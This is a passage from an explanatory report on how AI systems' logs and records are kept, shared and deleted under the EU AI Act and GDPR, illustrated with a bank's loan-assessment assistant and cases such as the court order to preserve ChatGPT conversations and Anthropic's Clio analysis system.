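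The training-data summary is the only record the Act requires every model provider to publish. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) applies a scoring framework to published summaries and describes the Commission's template. The first part of the template identifies the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists the sources, including public datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers limits on text and data mining and the removal of illegal content. Readers can check whether a provider has completed each part and how specific its answers are. They would need access to the training data to check whether the summary is true, because a provider could complete every part and still omit a source.

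### What agent developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents, based on public information up to the end of 2025. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and another six showed only summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

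A trace shown on screen may disappear when the user closes the window, so it is not necessarily a log. An agent that displays nothing may still record every tool call on its developer's servers. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and they distinguish "none found" from "none". For many business products, they could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A bank would need to know this before buying, and could find out by running one application through the product and asking for the trace.

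Developers did little to fill the gaps. The team gave them four weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Nearly all of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the division of records between the bank and the model provider is typical of the market. HubSpot's agent builder divides the records further, because the customer designs the agent on HubSpot's platform and neither company can fully see what the other contributed.

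### What practitioners report

The US standards agency NIST asked practitioners about monitoring at three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on these workshops and 87 papers. The researchers sorted the participants' anonymous remarks by theme. This method can show which problems practitioners recognise, but not how many companies have them.

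One of these problems is fragmented logging. When parts of a system run in different places, engineers struggle to collect the records and put them in order. Participants also complained that they lacked standards for what to monitor, and that employees use AI tools through personal accounts. If a loan officer pasted an applicant's file into a private chatbot account, the bank would have no record of it, though the chatbot's developer might.

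Privacy came up repeatedly, and one participant asked how to review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner". Rao and colleagues also cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who wrote the Partnership on AI report, on two obstacles to sharing logs. The logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers not to share them.

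### What data-protection law allows

The bank's log entries about an applicant are personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. This is true even if they contain an application number instead of a name, because the bank can look up the number. Other details in the entries may also identify the applicant. Rao and colleagues cite research noting that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could reveal who was using it.

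Article 5 of the GDPR allows the bank to process only the personal data its purpose requires (data minimisation) and to keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). It sets no fixed retention period, so the bank has to justify each field and how long it is kept. The income figure behind a score is easy to justify, but a full copy of the payslip is harder. A German payslip, for instance, may show church tax and so reveal the applicant's religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The log also contains data about the loan officer. A record of how long each officer had a file open helps to test human oversight, but keeping it is also a way of monitoring employees.

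The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies "unless provided otherwise" in other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law. Lawyers could read this exception in two ways:

- The storage limitation rule is itself such a provision, so a bank that no longer needs a log after two months must delete it then.
- The six-month minimum is a legal obligation, which is one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows companies to process data, so only a law with a specific shorter period overrides it.

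The second reading seems better because, under the first, the minimum would disappear whenever a company decided it no longer needed its log. Under the second, data-protection law would mainly affect what goes into the log and how long the bank may keep it after the six months. The law allows a longer period, but the bank must be able to explain why it needs one. Teichmann calls for AI and data-protection authorities to issue coordinated guidance on personal data in audit trails.

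An applicant can ask the bank to erase personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR. The bank may refuse while the law requires it to keep the data, or while it needs the data for a legal claim. Article 18 also lets applicants require the bank to keep data it no longer needs, if they need the data for a legal claim. A refused applicant could use this right in the fifth month to stop the bank from deleting the log entries behind the decision, but only if the applicant knows about the right and asks in time.

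### Deleting an entry without breaking the log

Deletion can conflict with protection against tampering, because erasing an entry from a hash chain makes it impossible to recalculate the chain from the contents of the log. The usual solution is to chain a fingerprint of the entry instead of the entry itself:

c_i = H(s_i, e_i) and h_i = H(h_{i−1}, c_i)

Here e_i is the entry, s_i is a random secret stored with it, and H is the fingerprint function. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes e_i and s_i but keeps c_i. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that an entry existed. Without the secret, nobody can test guesses about the entry's content, such as every possible income between €1,000 and €5,000. The bank would have to build this in from the start.

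Deletion is even harder if a company has trained a model on the data. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others do not explain whether or how the company removes a user's data from its training data on request. Removing the data would not change models already trained on it. To find those models, the company would need a detailed lineage record, which Annex XI does not require.

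### Contracts under which the model provider stores nothing

Model providers commonly keep API prompts and replies for a short time, often 30 days, to detect abuse. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not keep the prompt or the reply after generating the reply. Such contracts may contain exceptions, for example for suspected crimes. They appeal to banks, hospitals and law firms, which owe confidentiality to their customers.

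| Record | Ordinary contract | Zero-retention contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | Bank, and the model provider for a limited time | Bank only |
| Time, request number, model version | Both | Both, if the provider keeps technical data |
| Retrieved documents, stored score, officer's decision | Bank | Bank |

Under a zero-retention contract, the bank or its vendor can still comply with the Act's logging rules, because the assistant can record the prompt and reply itself. But the bank's log is then the only copy, so if the bank lost or altered an entry, nobody else could supply the original. OpenAI and Hugging Face could connect their accounts of the July 2026 break-in only because each had its own records. A model provider that has to describe the inputs behind a serious incident would also depend entirely on the bank.

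The two companies could reduce this problem if the model provider kept a fingerprint of each prompt and reply but not the text. The bank would store the text and the secret used to make the fingerprint. If an authority later doubted the bank's log, the model provider could confirm whether the text matched. This check would reveal an altered prompt but couldn't recover a lost one. The companies would have to agree on it in advance, since the provider can't create the fingerprint after discarding the text.

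### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence. On 13 May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs it had promised to delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

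OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order affected consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. OpenAI said it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts.

The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations stopped on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep what it had already set aside. The parties then disputed how much of the logs OpenAI had to hand over. In November, the court ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

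The case showed that a court can override a promise to delete data. Zero retention protected customers better because there was no data to preserve, but an investigator would also have had no records to examine. The order applied only from the day the court issued it and could not restore conversations already deleted.

The GDPR also made it harder for OpenAI to justify keeping European users' conversations. A company can rely on a legal obligation to process personal data only if that obligation comes from EU or member state law. A US court order does not qualify by itself, so OpenAI needed another justification. An AI Office order to retain data under Article 75a of the AI Act would conflict much less with the GDPR, because it would rest on EU law.

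The sample was also suited to estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, which is a different question from the bank's. It contained twenty million of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI held, so the chance that it included any particular conversation was no more than about one in a thousand.

### Studying usage without reading conversations

Some developers analyse conversations in bulk so that their staff can learn from them without reading them. Wan and colleagues describe Anthropic as a leader in publishing usage data, partly because it released findings from one million consumer conversations. Anthropic produced them with Clio, a system that Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024. It works in five steps:

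1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as "user wants help assessing a self-employed person's income", leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar lists, and groups those that are close together.
3. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary for it.
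4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, because a small group could identify someone.
5. A language model checks the remaining summaries for private information, and the system arranges them into broader and narrower topics for staff to browse.

This can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. If thousands of people began using a general chatbot to assess borrowers, the developer could notice the trend without reading any individual's financial details. That would be valuable for monitoring under the Code of Practice.

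Reconstructing one case requires the details that Clio removes. The refused applicant's conversation would become one of perhaps 4,000 in a group about income assessment, and the group's summary would not contain the prompt, the misread payslip, the score or the model version. Rare failures may disappear altogether. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times in a sample of one million, which is too few to form a separate group if the system discards groups with fewer than 50 users.

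According to Rao and colleagues, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between privacy and detail. They also warn that Clio can't determine for certain what a user intended, and that patterns in Claude's conversations may not hold for other AI systems. Clio has to process the original conversations before they are deleted. Anthropic said in 2024 that it excluded some customers with zero-retention agreements, so the analysis may miss some of the most sensitive business uses.

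### Trade secrets, storage costs and theft

A model provider may hold useful records and refuse to share them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a list of questions, such as which outputs a company treats as signs of risk, and considered what evidence could answer each. A company can often run its own tests on the inner workings of an open model, but for a closed model it may have to rely on whatever documentation the provider supplies.

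Punzi and colleagues conclude that trade secrets and unequal bargaining power leave gaps that the Code of Practice does not close, although the company building the system remains legally responsible for it. They expect written agreements under Article 25(4) to help, but the AI Office had not yet published its voluntary model terms for these agreements. They identify what a company would need to ask model providers for, but do not measure how often providers refuse.

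Trade secrets are a weaker defence against an applicant than against a vendor. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that considers this information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's, rather than deciding for itself to withhold it.

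Storage cost is often not a good reason for a bank to limit what it logs. The prompt and reply in the sample log entry contain about 3,700 tokens, or roughly 15 kilobytes of text. At that size, a year's 100,000 applications would take up 1.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Even the full output probabilities, at 57 megabytes per reply, would take up 5.7 terabytes, which would fit on a single large hard drive. A model provider with a billion such requests a day would accumulate 15 terabytes of text daily, which a large company could afford to store. The full probabilities would add 57,000 terabytes a day, which it would probably not want to keep.

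Using the logs probably costs more than storing them, so a bank that can store every trace cheaply may still have nobody to read them. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned the costs of computing, human reviewers, and hiring people who understand AI.

Theft is a more serious objection. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret access keys. A bank's complete traces would be even more attractive to criminals because they combine identity details, payslips and credit scores. Encryption and strict access rules reduce this risk, but the bank can remove it only by deleting the traces.

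### How long to keep a log

The argument for keeping more records is that harm such as discrimination often appears late. Anthropic could discover its January 2026 incident months later only because it still had the transcripts. Because deletion can't be undone, keeping a record lets a company decide later whether it needs it.

However, nearly all log entries concern people who will never complain, and all of those people bear the risk of a leak. Companies may also find new uses for the stored data, such as training models or ranking employees, and litigants may demand access to it. In several of the published failures, more records would not have helped because staff already had the evidence.

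The case for longer retention is much stronger for a loan refusal than for a casual chat. A refusal can seriously affect someone's life, the bank already holds the applicant's file, and the number of records is manageable. A general chatbot collects confessions, medical worries and idle questions from millions of people, and few of these conversations will ever matter to an investigation. The chatbot's developer could reasonably delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks and keep only those connected with a suspected incident, although this would sometimes lose evidence of a fault nobody had noticed yet.

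The bank could also delete its log in stages. It might keep the complete trace for a year, then remove the prompt, the payslip text and the officer's screen times. It would keep the score, the income figure, the model and policy versions, and the officer's decision until the period for legal claims expired, or longer if financial-services law required it. After the first year, nobody could rerun the model on the original prompt, but the applicant could still find out which income figure the bank had used.
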